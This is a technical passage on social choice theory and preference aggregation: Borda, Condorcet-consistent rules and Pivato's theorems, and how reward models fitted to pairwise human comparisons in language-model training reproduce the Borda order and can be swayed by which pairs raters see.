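Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, extended the analysis beyond uniform utilities. They assume that each person's utility for each alternative is an independent draw from a single distribution, which can have almost any shape. Sort one person's $N$ draws from lowest to highest, and call the $k$-th of them $U_{(k)}$. Statisticians call this an order statistic. If $n_k(a)$ people rank $a$ in place $k$, the expected average utility of $a$, given everyone's rankings, is

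$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k(a)\,E\big[U_{(k)}\big].$$

This formula uses all the information about $a$ in the rankings. Under these assumptions, choosing the alternative with the highest value therefore gives an expected average utility at least as high as any other rule based only on rankings, including any Condorcet-consistent rule. This choice is a scoring rule with the expected order statistics as scores. The result holds for any number of people.

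Even the best use of rankings can often miss the best alternative. *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, an earlier working paper by Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2006), calculates how often different rules select the utilitarian optimum with two voters, three alternatives and uniform utilities. The Borda rule selects it 73.9% of the time and plurality voting 64.2%. A rule that gives second place some points, but less than half as many as first place, does slightly better than Borda at 74.3%. This is partly because, when the two voters have opposite rankings, all three alternatives have the same expected total utility, but the one both voters rank second is the best only 30% of the time. So the rule with the highest expected total utility need not be the one that selects the optimum most often, at least with two voters.

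Pivato shows that in a large population the right scoring rule agrees almost perfectly with the utilitarian optimum, rather than just doing better than other rules. He proves this in two models. Both include the assumptions about intensity from his averaging argument and assume that the best alternative's average utility exceeds the next best's by more than some constant, however large the population.

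The model behind Theorem 5.2 places no restrictions on people's rankings. Each person draws $N$ utilities from the same distribution and assigns the highest to the alternative they rank first, the next highest to their second, and so on. Different people's draws are independent of each other and of their intensities, but one person's utilities may be correlated with each other. The scoring rule gives each place in a ranking a score equal to the expected utility of the alternative in that place. According to the theorem, the probability that this rule chooses a utilitarian optimum approaches 1 as the population grows.

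In the model behind Theorem 5.1, each person independently draws utilities for all the alternatives from a single distribution, then ranks the alternatives by utility. The distribution stays the same if we swap the names of the alternatives, so no alternative has an advantage before the draw. The conclusion is the same as in Theorem 5.2. Pivato derives it by taking the resulting rankings as given, applying Theorem 5.2 to them, and averaging over all possible rankings.

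### A difficulty with interchangeable alternatives

Theorem 5.1 has a problem if the alternatives are interchangeable in advance, because they then all have the same expected utility. Since people are independent, the law of large numbers makes every alternative's average utility approach this common value as the population grows. The gap between the highest and second-highest averages shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which contradicts Pivato's assumption that it stays above a constant.

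Pivato notices this for the special case where each person's utilities for different alternatives are independent, and calls the outcome "unrealistically trivial". He claims that the more general model of Theorem 5.1 avoids this outcome, but that seems mistaken. Each alternative's average still converges to the common value when a person's utilities for two alternatives are correlated.

We also can't just drop the assumption of a constant gap. With two alternatives, uniform utilities and equal intensities, every scoring rule reduces to a majority vote. As the population grows, the difference in average utility and the margin of votes (as a share of the population) shrink at the same rate, and their correlation stays at $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. Two normal quantities with mean 0 and correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The majority therefore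 picks the better alternative only about 80% of the time, and adding more voters does not improve this.

These mistakes do very little harm, because the alternatives are almost equally good. Pivato also gives a version of Theorem 5.2 without the constant gap, in which the chosen alternative is probably within any given distance of the best. He notes that one could prove a similar version of Theorem 5.1. However, in a large population of this kind, a random choice would also come within that distance.

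Another measure of a voting rule is the share of the available gain it captures, where the gain is the total welfare that the best alternative adds over a random choice. With $N$ alternatives, uniform utilities and a large population, the Borda winner captures $\sqrt{N/(N+1)}$ of this gain on average. This share is 87% for three alternatives and 95% for ten, which fits Weber's finding about elections with many candidates.

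Theorem 5.2 avoids this difficulty because it takes the rankings as given. If 60% of people rank B, R, G and 40% rank R, G, B, the gap between the average scores of B and R is the same however many people there are. So Theorem 5.2 is the result to rely on. But it makes the strong assumption that people with completely different rankings get the same expected utility from their first choice, the same from their second, and so on.

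### When the right scores are Borda's

Suppose there are three alternatives, and each person's utilities are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, which can be uniform, normal, or peaked at both ends. The expected utility of a person's second choice is then exactly halfway between those of their first and last choices, so the Borda rule has the right scores. Pivato points out that this confirms a conjecture that Apesteguia and colleagues based on simulations.

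With more than three alternatives, a symmetric distribution of utilities no longer guarantees equal steps in expected utility from one place to the next, but a uniform distribution still does. The expected value of the $k$-th lowest of $N$ uniform draws between 0 and 1 is $k/(N+1)$, so each place is worth $1/(N+1)$ more than the one below it.

Normal utilities give unequal steps. Pivato works out the scores for seven alternatives, scaled to run from 1 for first place to $-1$ for last:

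| Place | Best score for normal utilities | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.560 | 0.667 |
| 3rd | 0.261 | 0.333 |
| 4th | 0 | 0 |
| 5th | −0.261 | −0.333 |
| 6th | −0.560 | −0.667 |
| 7th | −1 | −1 |

Most draws from a normal distribution fall near the middle, so if utilities are normally distributed, the middle-ranked alternatives have similar utilities, while the best and the worst tend to stand apart. The Borda rule spaces all ranks equally and therefore understates how far first place is above the others. Suppose everybody ranks one of seven responses third, while 45% rank another first and 55% rank it fifth. On a scale from −1 for last place to 1 for first, the Borda rule scores the consistent third choice higher, by 0.333 to 0.267. With normal utilities, the divisive response is better, by 0.307 to 0.261. Choosing the wrong one loses only 0.046, about 2% of the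 difference between first and last place, and the two sets of scores disagree about this pair only when between 41% and 50% of people rank the divisive response first. If normal utilities are a fair description, using the Borda rule with seven alternatives does little harm.

The Borda rule's equally spaced scores are not optimal when the distribution of utilities is skewed. Apesteguia and colleagues explain that a rule should discriminate most where utilities are likely to be far apart. They prove that if the density falls throughout, so that low utilities are more common than high ones, the gaps between the optimal scores grow towards the top, and the rule moves closer to plurality voting. If the density rises throughout, the gaps are largest at the bottom, and the rule moves closer to counting only last places.

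For the exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones, the expected utilities of three alternatives, from last place to first, are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The middle alternative is 1/2 above the last and 1 below the first, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it scores 1/3, while the Borda rule gives it 1/2.

### The middle score in the 60/40 example

Let $m$ be the middle place's score on this scale. As before, R averages $0.4 + 0.6m$ and B averages 0.6, so R leads if $m$ exceeds 1/3. The exponential distribution gives $m = 1/3$, so R and B tie.

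| Distribution of utilities | $m$ | Average for R | Average for B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential turned around, with a long tail of low values | 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | R |
| Uniform, normal or otherwise symmetric | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | R |
| Density falling in a straight line to zero | 3/7 | 0.66 | 0.60 | R |
| Exponential | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| Power law, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$ | 1/4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |

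Moderate skew is not enough to overturn the Borda result. B is the better response only if the 60 raters lose, on average, more than twice as much in going from B to R as in going from R to G. This could easily happen if a user asks for code and only B works. If the user asks for a birthday message and both B and R are fine, $m$ is probably close to 1 and R is better by a wide margin. The right scores therefore depend on the prompt, and a developer who uses the same scores for all prompts will be wrong about some prompts.

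### Do all raters and all alternatives fit the same scores?

The argument for scoring rules assumes that a place has the same expected utility no matter who does the ranking and which alternative is in that place. If this is false, the estimate for alternative $a$ has a bias of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_{k_i(a)} - E[u_i(a)]\Big),$$

which a larger population does not reduce.

In the 60/40 example, only the 60 raters in B's camp rank B or R in the middle, so only their middle place affects the choice between the two. Suppose they value R at 0.2, while the other 40 value their middle response, G, at 0.95. The average value of a middle place across all 100 raters is then $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.5$, which matches Borda's equal steps. The Borda rule still elects R, even though R's true average is only $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$ and B's is 0.60. Every rater's values span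 the same range, from 0 to 1, so this problem is separate from one camp caring more than the other.

Near-copies of an alternative also break the assumption. Suppose a developer adds a fourth response, B′, which is almost identical to B but which everybody likes slightly less. The 60 now rank B, B′, R, G, and the 40 rank R, G, B, B′. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B wins with 220 points to R's 180, whereas R won by 140 to 120 without B′. Nobody's utility for B or R has changed. The Borda rule gives the step from first to second place the same weight for everyone, although the step from B to B′ is tiny for the 60 and the step from R to G may be large for the 40.

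Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, sees a severe defect in this sensitivity of the Borda rule to near-copies and to alternatives that everybody likes less than some other alternative. He proposes letting the weights of pairwise comparisons depend on people's rankings instead of weighting all comparisons equally. The defect seems especially relevant to AI training, since responses sampled from one language model can easily be near-copies of each other.

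However, the assumption can also fail without doing harm. Suppose every response has a quality that benefits everybody equally, and each person's utility is this quality plus a personal taste, drawn independently from the same distribution for every person and response. If there are two responses, tastes are normal, and the qualities differ by half the standard deviation of the difference in tastes, about 69% of people prefer the better response. On average, they gain about 1.0 standard deviations from getting it instead of the other response, while the remaining 31% lose about 0.64. A first place is therefore worth more to the majority than to the minority, which violates the assumption but strengthens the case for the majority's choice.

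The same is true with more than two responses. In a large population, the response with the highest quality has the highest average utility, and people also rank it high more often than any other. The Borda rule therefore ranks it first, as would any other scoring rule that gives more points for each higher place, even if the distribution of tastes is very skewed. The exact scores matter most when people divide into groups that want different things, as in the 60/40 example.

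Simulations also show that the Borda rule can tolerate some violations of the assumption. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, placed voters and candidates in a space of one or more dimensions, and varied their numbers, how widely the candidates were spread and how the dimensions were correlated. Voters in this kind of model prefer candidates who are close to them, so the value of a second place depends on where the candidates stand. The Borda rule still did well on average utility, and plurality voting did badly. Merrill's populations were artificial, so these results don't show that the violations in a particular set of ratings are harmless.

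### Surveying utilities before choosing a rule

Pivato advises surveying a sample of people before choosing the voting rule. The survey can also supply the score for each place. Suppose it finds that, among four alternatives, people's second and third choices are worth 90% and 75% as much to them as their favourite, and their last choice is worth 0. The right scores are then 100, 90, 75 and 0, instead of Borda's 100, 67, 33 and 0. These scores mainly penalise alternatives that people rank last.

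In the 60/40 example, the survey would ask people in B's camp where they place R on a scale from G (0) to B (1). If their answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a sample of 100 would estimate the average to within about 0.06, with 95% confidence. This is precise enough to tell 1/2 from 1/3, but not 0.35 from 1/3. Pooling the two camps could give an average of 0.5 and hide the problem, so the survey should estimate the value of each place separately for people with different rankings, and for different kinds of response.

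Even a survey of the right people can mislead if each person answers on their own scale from 0 to 1. With exponential utilities, the middle alternative averages 0.39 on these scales, but the right score is 1/3. The average is too high because people whose utilities span a wide range tend to have a middle alternative relatively close to their last, and the 0-to-1 scale gives them no more weight than anyone else. In the 60/40 example, a developer who used 0.39 would choose R by 0.63 to 0.60, although the two responses are equally good.

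A developer who can survey utilities might not need rankings for a single decision, because the survey already estimates the average utility of each alternative. The two stages make more sense when there are many similar decisions. A developer could collect careful ratings for a few hundred prompts, work out what each place in a ranking is worth, and apply these scores to a much larger number of cheap rankings. This works only as far as the new prompts resemble the surveyed ones, and a developer would probably need different scores for code, medical questions and small talk.

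## Majority winners and total welfare

A majority vote between two responses ignores their positions in each voter's full ranking, so it requires no assumption about how much a second place is worth. It also discards the little information that rankings contain about strength of preference. Even so, *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, working paper 2014, journal article 2015) identifies conditions under which the Condorcet winner has the highest average utility.

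### Medians and means

Take two alternatives, $a$ and $b$, and let

$$d_i = u_i(a) - u_i(b)$$

be the difference in utility between them for person $i$. All utilities here are on the shared scale, so they already include intensity. Alternative $a$ has the higher average utility if the mean of these differences is positive. A majority prefers $a$ if more than half of the differences are positive, which means that their median is positive. So the majority picks the better alternative exactly when the mean and the median have the same sign. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* makes the same point in terms of voters: majority voting follows the median voter, while a utilitarian planner would follow the mean voter.

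Pivato calls a set of utilities "reasonable" if, for every pair of alternatives, the mean and median of the voters' utility differences have the same sign. Let $a^*$ be the utilitarian optimum for such a set and $b$ any other alternative. The mean of $u_i(a^*) - u_i(b)$ is positive, so the median is too, and a majority prefers $a^*$ to $b$. Therefore $a^*$ is the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses it. Majority preference also ranks the other alternatives by average utility, so it has no cycles.

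The signs always agree when the mean difference is larger than the standard deviation of the differences. To see why, suppose that the mean $\mu$ is positive and the standard deviation is $\sigma$. By the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the share of people who do not prefer $a$ is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mu^2},$$

which is below one half if $\mu > \sigma$.

This condition is hard to meet. If everybody gains or loses the same amount, it holds only when the majority is larger than 85%. It also implies that a majority that picks the worse of two alternatives lowers average utility by at most one standard deviation. But the standard deviation is large when a minority has a lot at stake. In the Pell Grant example, hiding the information lowers average utility by 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

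### Large populations

For closer decisions, Pivato uses a probabilistic model in which each person's list of utilities is an independent draw from one joint distribution with finite variance. One person's utilities for different alternatives may be correlated, and some people may care much more than others. Pivato proves that if the mean and median of the difference in utility are non-zero and have the same sign for every pair of alternatives, the probability of a reasonable set of utilities approaches 1 as the population grows.

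Normally distributed utilities qualify if every alternative has a different mean. The difference between two jointly normal utilities is normal, so its mean is also its median. Because the means differ, the gaps in average utility persist in a large population instead of vanishing as they do when the alternatives are interchangeable. Pivato notes that if two alternatives tie for the highest mean, one of them will very probably be the Condorcet winner, and either is close to optimal.

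To find out how large the population has to be, consider one pair of alternatives and $n$ people. The mean of their differences could have the wrong sign by chance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most $C/n$, where $C$ is the variance of the difference divided by the square of its mean, for whichever pair makes this ratio largest. The median could also have the wrong sign, but this probability falls exponentially with $n$. With $N$ alternatives there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so for large $n$

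$$P(\text{not reasonable}) < \frac{N^2}{2}\left(2\sqrt{n}\,q^n + \frac{C}{n}\right),$$

where $q$ is a number below 1 that depends on how close the closest vote is likely to be.

Pivato gives an example with seven alternatives, 10,000 voters, $C = 10$ and $q = 0.98$. The term with $q^n$ is negligible, and the other is $24.5 \times 10/10{,}000$, or about 2.5%. With $C = 10$, the mean difference in the closest pair is about a third of the standard deviation. If utilities are normally distributed, about 62% of people would prefer the better alternative, and even 100 people would get both signs right for that pair about 99% of the time.

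A single distribution can contain rival camps, so drawing everybody from the same one is less unrealistic than it may seem. In the 60/40 example, each person could have a 60% chance of belonging to B's camp and a 40% chance of belonging to R's. The restrictive assumption is that means and medians agree in the distribution. If they disagree there, they will almost certainly disagree in a large population too. The theorem therefore deals with chance differences between the population and the distribution, but it doesn't establish whether the distribution is reasonable. Pivato regards that as an empirical question, whose answer probably depends on both the society and the decision.

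The mean and median of $d_i$ do agree when each response has a quality that benefits everybody equally and people's tastes are independent draws from one distribution. Even if tastes are very skewed, the difference between a person's tastes for two responses is symmetric around zero, because swapping the responses only changes its sign. The mean and median then both equal the difference in quality, so a majority vote with many voters picks the better response, as does the Borda rule.

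### Preferences as distances

Political scientists often represent alternatives as points in a space, for example with taxes on one axis and public spending on another. Each person has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it. In one dimension, if a person with ideal point $x$ loses utility in proportion to the square of the distance, then

$$u(a) - u(b) = (b-x)^2 - (a-x)^2 = (b-a)(a+b-2x).$$

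This is linear in $x$, so a majority picks the better alternative whenever the mean and median ideal points lie on the same side of the midpoint between $a$ and $b$. If ideal points are symmetric around a centre, the mean and median coincide, and the alternative closest to the centre has the highest average utility and wins the majority vote.

Pivato proves a similar result for any number of dimensions. In a large population, the alternative closest to the centre of the voters' ideal points is very likely to be both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian optimum. This holds if the ideal points are distributed the same way in every direction from their centre and each further unit of distance from a voter's ideal point lowers that voter's utility by more than the one before. It also holds if utility falls with squared distance and the ideal points are normally distributed, even if people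 vary more on one issue than on another.

When preferences are lopsided, the majority can choose the answer with lower total welfare. Suppose 60% of users want an answer of 100 words and 40% want one of 400, and the choice is between answers of 100 and 250 words. The majority picks the shorter one. The median ideal length is 100 words and the mean is 220, so they lie on opposite sides of 175, the midpoint between the two answers. If loss is the squared distance from a user's ideal length, the average loss is 36,000 for the shorter answer and 22,500 for the longer one, so the majority is wrong. If loss is the distance itself, the averages are 120 and 150, and the majority is right. Which answer is better therefore depends both on the lengths users want and on how quickly an answer gets worse as it moves away from them.

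Even with symmetry, the majority winner can fail to maximize total welfare if the loss levels off with distance. Suppose 45% of readers are beginners, 45% are experts and 10% are in between, and an explanation helps only readers at its own level. Beginners slightly prefer an intermediate explanation to an expert one, and experts slightly prefer it to a beginner one. The intermediate explanation then beats each of the others by 55 to 45, although it helps only 10% of readers and either of the others would help 45%. The Borda rule also picks the intermediate explanation. If the readers in between split evenly over their second choice, it gets 110 points per 100 readers and the others get 95 each.

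### Means and medians in the 60/40 example

If everyone's utility is again 1 for their first choice, 0.5 for their second and 0 for their last, the differences are as follows.

| Difference | For the 60 | For the 40 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R minus B | −0.5 | +1 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| R minus G | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B minus G | +1 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1 |

The signs differ only for R and B, but that pair decides the winner. The majority elects B, although R has the higher average utility. Using 10,000 raters instead of 100 would not change the result if the camps kept their shares.

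When a majority picks the option with lower total welfare, it is typically because the differences are skewed like this, with many small losses on one side and fewer but larger gains on the other. Skew does no harm when it favours the majority, as in the last row of the table, where the 60 also have more at stake than the 40.

Now suppose that the average intensities are 1.2 in B's camp and 0.7 in R's. The difference between R and B becomes −0.6 for the 60 and +0.7 for the 40. Its mean is −0.08 and its median is −0.6. Both are negative, so the majority's choice, B, gives more total welfare than R. The Borda rule wrongly elects R because its justification requires intensity to be unrelated to preference, and here the two are related. Majority rules still choose correctly in such cases as long as the relationship doesn't put the mean and the median on opposite sides of zero.

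### Incompatible assumptions

| | Borda rule | Condorcet-consistent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Places in a ranking | Each has the same expected utility for everybody, and the steps are equal | No assumption |
| Intensity | Unrelated to how people rank | May go with preference, if mean and median still agree |
| Rankings | Any | Must produce no majority cycles |
| Adding a third response | Can reverse the order of the other two | Does not affect the vote between the other two |

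If both sets of assumptions held in a large population, both kinds of rule would choose the utilitarian optimum, so they would agree except when alternatives nearly tied in average utility. So when the Borda rule clearly disagrees with the majorities, at least one set of assumptions must be false.

In the 60/40 example, let $a$ be the average gain to the 60 from getting B instead of R, and $b$ the average loss to the 40. Borda's assumptions imply that $b = 2a$, since the 60 move up one place and the 40 move down two. The majority is right only if $b$ is less than $1.5a$. Choosing a voting rule here therefore means making an assumption about the distribution of utilities, and the rankings don't show which assumption is better. A rule can still pick the right option when its assumptions are not exactly true. The Borda rule, for instance, is still right if $b$ is $1.6a$ or ten times $a$.

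A survey could help if it measured utilities on a shared scale. With the utilities in the table, the difference between R and B has a standard deviation of about 0.73, so the survey would need about 210 people to estimate the mean difference of +0.1 to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. Establishing that a majority prefers B would take only about 90 people, so it is easier to find out which option the majority prefers than whether that option has the higher total utility.

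In elections, the choice between the rules rarely matters. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys of 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The paper turned the ratings into rankings and found that 93.4% of the Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. It illustrates the exceptions with a 60/40 split that has the same rankings as the example of B, R and G.

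*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) tested directly how often the rules elect the candidate with the highest total utility. The study formed 126,637 three-candidate elections from German surveys that asked people to rate politicians between 1977 and 2008. With the ratings treated as utilities, the Borda rule elected the best candidate 95.4% of the time and plurality voting 90.3%. Minimax, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest, did so 95.2% of the time.

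On this evidence, it hardly matters which of the two approaches one uses. However, Green-Armytage and colleagues caution that they don't know how comparable the ratings are between people. The scale also has a fixed top and bottom, so someone with a hundred times as much at stake as everyone else can't give more extreme ratings than they can. The data therefore leave out the cases where a majority would do the most damage, and where the Borda rule might not do much better.

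They also tried American survey data and four mathematical models. In a one-dimensional spatial model, Condorcet-consistent rules did better than every scoring rule. This fits Pivato's theorem, since the ideal points were normally distributed. It also shows that scoring rules, which Apesteguia and colleagues proved optimal for independent utilities, are not optimal for every kind of population. With the other five sources of data, including an eight-dimensional spatial model, a scoring rule was best or tied for best among the rules based on rankings. The eight-dimensional model also has the symmetry that Pivato's theorem requires, but the theorem is about large populations, and each election had only 99 voters.

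The Black rule combines the two approaches by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. In *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the "best" candidate?*, Tideman and Plassmann (2014) simulated elections with the same statistical structure as real ones and found that this rule tended to perform better than the 13 others they tried, especially with few voters.

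The case for following majorities is stronger if people might vote strategically. In the German data, Green-Armytage and colleagues found that some group of voters could gain by misreporting their preferences in 38% of elections under the Borda rule, 15% under minimax and only 2% under Condorcet-Hare. Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff. With honest votes, it elected the best candidate 95.2% of the time, so in these elections it gave a lot of protection against strategic voting with very little loss.

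### Majority cycles

In a majority cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least one majority must be wrong about total welfare. If all three were right, A would have higher total welfare than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. We can't tell from the majorities alone which one is wrong.

How often cycles happen depends on how structured people's preferences are. If everyone ranks three alternatives at random, a large population has a cycle about 9% of the time. Barbaro and Kurella found far fewer in their election surveys. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared when they reweighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. They also looked for cycles among alternatives that didn't win. Of 8,099 sets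 of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) had a cycle.

Their explanation is that voters' preferences largely follow ideology. If everybody judged parties purely by their distance on a left–right scale, nobody would rank the middle one of any three parties last, and there could be no cycle. Real voters are less consistent, but cycles are still avoided if relatively few of them rank the middle party last. In the Dutch election of 2017, fewer than 20% of respondents put the centrist party D66 last among the three leading contenders, and about 80% had rankings that fitted a single scale. D66 was the Condorcet winner, although it got only 12% of the vote.

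Other researchers have found likely cycles in a Danish election in 1994 and the US presidential election in 2016. In a study of 196 parliamentary elections, Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis usually found no party that strictly qualified as a Condorcet winner, although every election had at least one that met a weaker definition. Cycles in national elections are probably rare, but that doesn't show that majorities choose the option with the highest total welfare. The 60/40 example has no cycle, and its majority winner can still be the worse response.

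Election data are also a poor guide to how people rank chatbot responses. The surveys covered at most nine parties or candidates, whereas a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses, which may differ in accuracy, length, tone and political slant. Barbaro and Kurella note that simulations consistently produce more cycles when there are more alternatives and preferences are more random. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles arise under mild conditions in a probabilistic model of how individuals rank responses. It also shows that if and only if there are no cycles, each response can be given a score so that the one the majority prefers in any pair has the higher score. These results show that cycles are a real possibility, but not how common they are among actual raters.

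A response that is much better than the rest for nearly everybody will beat all the others, so it can't be part of a cycle. Cycles are more likely among responses of similar quality, and choosing the wrong one of these often reduces total welfare only slightly. The loss can be large when a cycle arises from disagreement between groups with very different stakes, because the best response for the group with the most at stake may be far better on average than the others.

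Pivato suggests that the Copeland rule might still do well when utilities are only close to reasonable. Suppose each majority has a small chance of being wrong, this chance shrinks as the gap in average utility grows, and the errors are independent. An alternative's balance of wins and losses should then be a good guide to its place in the utilitarian order. He leaves this as a question for future research. The errors may well not be independent, since a minority with a lot at stake can make several majorities wrong at once. Copeland also gives a three-way tie when there are only three alternatives and they form a cycle, because each has one win and one loss.

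With only a few raters per prompt, the majority among them may also differ from the majority in the population. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* examines this problem with samples from election surveys in Germany, France and the United States, which rarely contained cycles. But a sample without a cycle can still have the wrong majority. If 60% of a population prefer B to R, a majority of a random panel of five will favour R about 32% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 101 about 2% of the time.

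## What training on pairwise comparisons computes

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule would, but only under idealised conditions. When those conditions fail, the winner can depend on factors unrelated to welfare, such as which pairs of responses the raters saw.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the fit can set each response's score $r(a)$ freely. Let $d = r(a) - r(b)$. The pair then adds

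$$-p(a,b)\log\sigma(d) - \big(1-p(a,b)\big)\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the loss, which is the quantity that fitting minimises. The derivative of $\log\sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$, so the derivative of the whole expression with respect to $d$ is

$$-p(a,b)\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) + \big(1-p(a,b)\big)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p(a,b).$$

This is the share of wins that the model predicts for $a$ over $b$, minus the actual share. Raising $r(a)$ changes $d$ by the same amount in every pair that contains $a$. At the minimum, a tiny change in $r(a)$ has no effect on the loss, so the differences for $a$ must add up to zero:

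$$\sum_{c \ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c).$$

Each response's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins, although the model may be wrong about every pair. Dividing this total by the number of rivals gives the response's average share of pairwise wins, which determines its place under the Borda rule.

It remains to show that more wins mean a higher score. Let $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$, summed over all responses $c$. At $t = r(a)$, the term for $a$ itself is $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, so $f(r(a))$ is $\tfrac12$ plus the wins of $a$. Therefore $a$ has more wins than $b$ exactly when $f(r(a)) > f(r(b))$. Since $f$ always increases with $t$, this happens exactly when $r(a) > r(b)$.

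This is Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues, and Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof. The idea of matching predicted wins to actual wins is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking the players in a tournament. Zermelo assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the theorem doesn't require this, because the shares $p(a,b)$ can come from any mixture of people who disagree.

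The proof does need the other conditions. With limited data, it still works for the shares in the sample if every pair has the same number of comparisons, but those shares may differ from the population's. If one response wins all its comparisons, no finite score fits best, because raising its score always improves the fit. A small penalty on squared scores solves this without changing the order. The problems are more serious when some pairs have more comparisons than others, or when the fit can't set each score freely.

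A developer who has only pairwise comparisons also cannot correct Borda's equal steps. Suppose one rater ranks X, Y, Z and another ranks Z, Y, X. Every pair splits one to one, and the same happens if the two raters instead rank Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y. But if a second place is worth a third of a first place, Y comes last in the first case and X comes last in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only scoring rule computable from pairwise shares. To correct the steps, a developer whose survey shows that a second place is worth only a third of a first would have to keep the raters' full rankings instead of splitting them into pairs.

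### Fitted scores in the 60/40 example

With all three pairs equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for R, 0 for B and −1.24 for G.

| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| R over B | 40% | 58% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |
| R over G | 100% | 82% |

R's two predicted shares add up to 1.40, as its actual shares do, but the model predicts that most raters prefer R to B when 60% actually prefer B. More data would not correct this, since the shares in the table are already exact. To reproduce B's 60% against both R and G, the model would have to give R and G the same score, so it could not also predict that everybody prefers R to G.

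The next stage of training can make a small lead much larger. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model then gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely, $\beta = 1$ gives R 51%, B 38% and G 11%. With $\beta = 10$, R gets 95%, and the 60 raters who prefer B see it only about 5% of the time.

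Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on a small language model, Gemma 2 2b, with 2,048 simulated comparisons. After RLHF, the model gave R almost every time. When they left G out of the data, it gave B almost every time. The reward model was a neural network instead of a list of free scores, but with only three one-word answers, it could probably set each score freely.

Cleaning the labels can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers take a majority vote among the raters of a pair and discard the dissenting labels as noise. In the example, B then beats R and G in every remaining comparison, and R beats G, so the fitted order becomes B, R, G, as under the Copeland rule. Discarding the dissenting labels seems harmless if the 40 raters made mistakes, but if they have different needs, it removes the only evidence that B is bad for them.

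### Which pairs the raters see

Suppose raters compare only R with B and B with G. The fit now gives B a score of 0 and both R and G a score of −0.41. B therefore ranks first and R and G tie, even though every rater prefers R to G.

Smaller imbalances in how often raters see each pair can also decide the winner. Suppose raters compare R with B as often as they compare B with G. R comes first if they compare R with G more than a third as often as either of those pairs, and B comes first if they do so less than a third as often. A developer might also ask for extra comparisons of R and B to decide between the two leading responses. If raters see that pair more than twice as often as each of the others, B wins.

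In practice, the responses often come from the language model itself, so some are more common than others. The version of the theorem in Halpern and colleagues covers this. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank each response by its chance of beating a random draw. Let $q_R$, $q_B$ and $q_G$ be the shares of the three responses, and count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. R's chance minus B's is

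$$0.4\,q_G - 0.1\,(q_R + q_B) = 0.5\,q_G - 0.1,$$

so R leads when G makes up more than 20% of the responses, and B leads when it makes up less. Nobody prefers G to R, and how often the model produces G has no bearing on how much good R or B does. A language model that improves with training would probably produce fewer responses like G. If the developer then collected new comparisons, B could overtake R without any rater having changed their mind.

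Near-copies have a similar effect. If the model produces four wordings of B for every R and G, and raters split evenly between the wordings, G's share falls to one sixth and B comes first. Extra copies of G would help R. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response according to how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that near-copies count for less. If this brings G's share back to a third, R leads again. The remedy assumes that raters' choices change only gradually as responses change, and someone must choose how to measure the distance between two responses. A measure based on wording could treat two answers as near-copies even though a small difference makes one of them dangerous.

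### When the scores agree with average utility

The Borda order can differ from the order of average utility, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two agree in one important case. Define a person's residual for a response as their utility for it minus its average utility across people. If residuals are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by average utility. The theorem also requires that the difference between two residuals has some chance of falling close to zero on either side.

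This is the earlier case, in which each rater's preference combines a quality that benefits everybody with independent personal tastes, and the better response wins more often. It also covers raters who agree about what is good but make random mistakes.

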